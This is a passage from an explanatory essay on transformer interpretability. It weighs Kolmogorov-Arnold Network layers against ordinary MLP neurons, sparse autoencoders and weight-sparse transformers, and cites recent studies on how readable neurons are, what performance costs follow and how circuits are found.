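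One plausible reason is that a single KAN layer can only add. For two inputs its output is $f(x_1,x_2) = \phi_1(x_1) + \phi_2(x_2)$, which forces

$$f(1,1) + f(0,0) = f(1,0) + f(0,1)$$

A single KAN layer adds separate functions of each input, so it can't output 1 when two binary inputs are both 1 and 0 otherwise. That would require $1 + 0 = 0 + 0$. An MLP neuron can compute this function with $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. The audited model can still combine coordinates through normalisation, attention and later layers. A feed-forward block with two KAN layers would remove the limit, but it would need many more curves and its hidden values would be harder to name.

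KAN layers did no better in larger models. On Wikipedia text, a 125-million-parameter model with MLPEdge layers had a perplexity of 20.96, worse than the ordinary MLP's 16.58. At 286 million parameters, the better of two GR-KAN models scored 0.890 bits per byte of text (lower is better), compared with 0.846 for SwiGLU. More training brought GR-KAN down to 0.862, still worse than SwiGLU after half as many steps. Each result comes from a single run, so they are a reason for caution but don't establish a trend.

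KAN layers are also slow. The Chebyshev layer does less than 1% more arithmetic than the MLP, yet it took 9.2 times as long on a laptop chip and 5.5 times as long on an NVIDIA A6000. Most of the time is spent evaluating the polynomials, and no one has optimised code for this as well as for matrix multiplication. Better software could close much of this gap.

### What a curve means when its input is one coordinate

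Suppose the audit finds a clean parabola on the edge from coordinate 17 to coordinate 202. Explaining what it does for the model requires knowing what coordinate 17 represents, and there may be no short answer. Interpretability researchers studying the residual stream mostly look for concepts in directions, which usually involve many coordinates. If concepts are represented this way, the parabola's output would depend a little on every concept with a component in coordinate 17.

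*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes an MLP neuron as detecting certain directions in the residual stream and then writing another vector to it. Training sets the input direction, so the neuron can respond to a concept spread over hundreds of coordinates, whereas a KAN edge can read only the coordinate it is attached to.

The output side is easier. Let $v$ be any direction that the layer writes to, such as an SAE feature. The amount that the KAN layer $F$ adds along $v$ is

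$$v \cdot F(x) = \sum_i g_i(x_i), \qquad g_i(x_i) = \sum_j v_j\,\phi_{j,i}(x_i)$$

This is still a sum of one-input curves, so a researcher studying one output feature has 384 curves to examine instead of 147,456. The layer has no single curve for an input concept, though, because moving $x$ along the concept's direction changes many coordinates together, and the effect depends on their starting values. For example, if $g_1(x_1) = x_1^2$, adding 1 to $x_1$ adds 1 to the output when $x_1 = 0$ and 5 when $x_1 = 2$.

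Training with KAN layers may push concepts towards individual coordinates. An MLP can work equally well with a rotated residual stream, because its first matrix can undo the rotation. A KAN layer can't undo it, so the model may work better if its concepts line up with the coordinates. Comparing SAE features in matched KAN and MLP models would show whether KAN layers have this effect.

The audit also does not show which tokens use which part of a curve. A curve may bend sharply in a region where inputs from the text almost never fall. Alves lists mapping edge activity for different tokens as future work, along with finding the edges responsible for talk about fish. Until someone does this, the audit describes only the shapes of the curves, and the researchers say that claims about circuits would need separate interventions.

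### Transformer tools on a model with KAN layers

Most standard interpretability tools work unchanged when a KAN layer replaces an MLP, because the KAN layer still reads from and adds to the residual stream. Attention maps, attention knockout, the logit and tuned lenses, probes, steering vectors and patching at a chosen token act on parts of the model that the replacement doesn't change. Researchers can also patch the KAN layer's whole output as they would an MLP's.

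Tools that rank hidden neurons by activation or describe them one by one cannot be used on the audited model's feed-forward layers, which have no hidden neurons. ROME edits facts by changing the second matrix of an MLP, and a spline KAN layer has no such matrix. The Chebyshev and GR-KAN designs keep both the neurons and the matrix, so these methods should work on them with little change.

SAEs can identify concepts that the curves alone don't reveal. Adler, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, replaced a transformer's feed-forward blocks with KAN layers made of polynomials. They trained SAEs on the model's activations and traced the resulting features to particular polynomials. In a case study, they identified polynomials involved in sentiment and altered them to change the model's outputs. On TinyStories,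 a collection of simple children's stories, their model reached a validation loss of 2.89, nearly the same as that of a GPT-2 baseline with more parameters.

Using both methods makes sense because the SAE identifies what a vector represents and the polynomial shows how the layer computed part of it. But this requires a second model, which KANs were supposed to make unnecessary, and SAEs have their own problems, such as features that change from one training run to the next. The near-tie in loss on simple stories is encouraging but limited evidence that KAN layers are a good replacement, because loss was a poor predictor of grammar scores on BabyLM.

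If editing a curve changes sentiment, the curve has some effect. To show that the curve's form explains the effect, the edit should change sentiment in the way and by the amount predicted, and equal edits to other active curves should not change it. The test also needs an MLP for comparison, because if researchers can trace an SAE feature to a few neurons and get the same control by scaling them, the polynomials have added little.

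### How readable ordinary neurons are

The case for replacing MLPs assumes that their neurons are hard to interpret, but several results from October and November 2026 suggest otherwise. The assumption was reasonable in 2023, when the median neuron in Anthropic's study of a small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

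Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so each neuron has two. Counting them separately makes sense in a gated layer, where a neuron's activation is

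$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot h)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot h)$$

and the neuron adds $a$ times a fixed vector to the residual stream. When $a$ changes sign, so does what the neuron adds. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, go further and separate all four combinations of signs for the two factors, because some have quite different functions.

The 90% figure is a rough estimate from preliminary audits. As Cammarata acknowledges, it depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single job. For example, one neuron began by detecting "iy", then detected "diy", and later also "do it yourself". Someone who had watched it develop might be more likely to call this one job than someone who saw only the final examples.

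Cammarata also reports that almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after changes of the kind that designers later adopted to help deep layers learn. The model size and training data stayed the same. If this holds up, ordinary design improvements can make neurons easy to interpret without replacing them with curves.

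Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests how well descriptions of neurons predict their activations. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. In a fairly easy test, a judge model given only the description could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron or was random text. In a harder test, replacing the neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from the description undid 73% of the damage caused by removing the originals.

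They also found that zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers raised the loss by only 2.9%, so describing the strong activations covers most of what matters. But a model that is sparse in this sense can still use a great many neurons. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if every neuron has a clear description, explaining one prediction in a large model may require a very long list of those descriptions.

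In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, adds "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs seem unrelated, but its output is the same both times. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could still add one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another. The readings are also limited to single tokens, as they are with the Jacobian lens.

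In their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods.

The work on neurons is recent, and some of it is informal. But researchers have described what neurons in models with billions of parameters respond to and checked those descriptions against text, while the audit of KAN edges in a 10-million-parameter model describes only the edges' shapes. A KAN layer would have to offer something that a readable neuron doesn't, and the best candidate is that its output is an exact sum of separate contributions.

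### Making the weights sparse instead

If the problem is the number of connections, another option is to keep the MLP but remove most of its connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron can then read from only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many of them.

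For each of 20 simple tasks, researchers searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do the task, replacing everything else with its average activation. At the same loss, these circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense one. One circuit, with nine connections, closes a string with a single or double quotation mark to match the opening one. A neuron in an early layer detects the opening mark, and a second neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

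Another circuit determines how the model closes a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far. If this account is right, a long list should dilute the signal and make the model miss a bracket. Long lists did cause this error, and dense models of similar ability made it too. No one has yet run a test like this on a KAN language model.

Making a model of fixed size sparser makes it less capable. Gao and colleagues call such models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and unlikely ever to reach the frontier. They had not been able to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. To work around these limits, they trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one and learned maps between their activations, so that the sparse models could help explain the dense one, but these results are preliminary.

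Even in sparse models, most individual weights are hard to describe briefly. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a rule for where in the text its removal would matter. They counted a rule as good if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. For example, if removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010, restoring it where the rule applies must reduce that increase to 0.0025 or less.

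On text the rule-writer had not seen, 15% of the nonzero weights passed reliably in one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models, compared with 9.6% in a second sparse model, 1.5% in that second model's dense twin, and 0.4% in Pythia-70M. The same procedure would work on a KAN, with edge functions in place of weights. It would score what the São Paulo model's curves do in text, and that score could be compared directly with these four.
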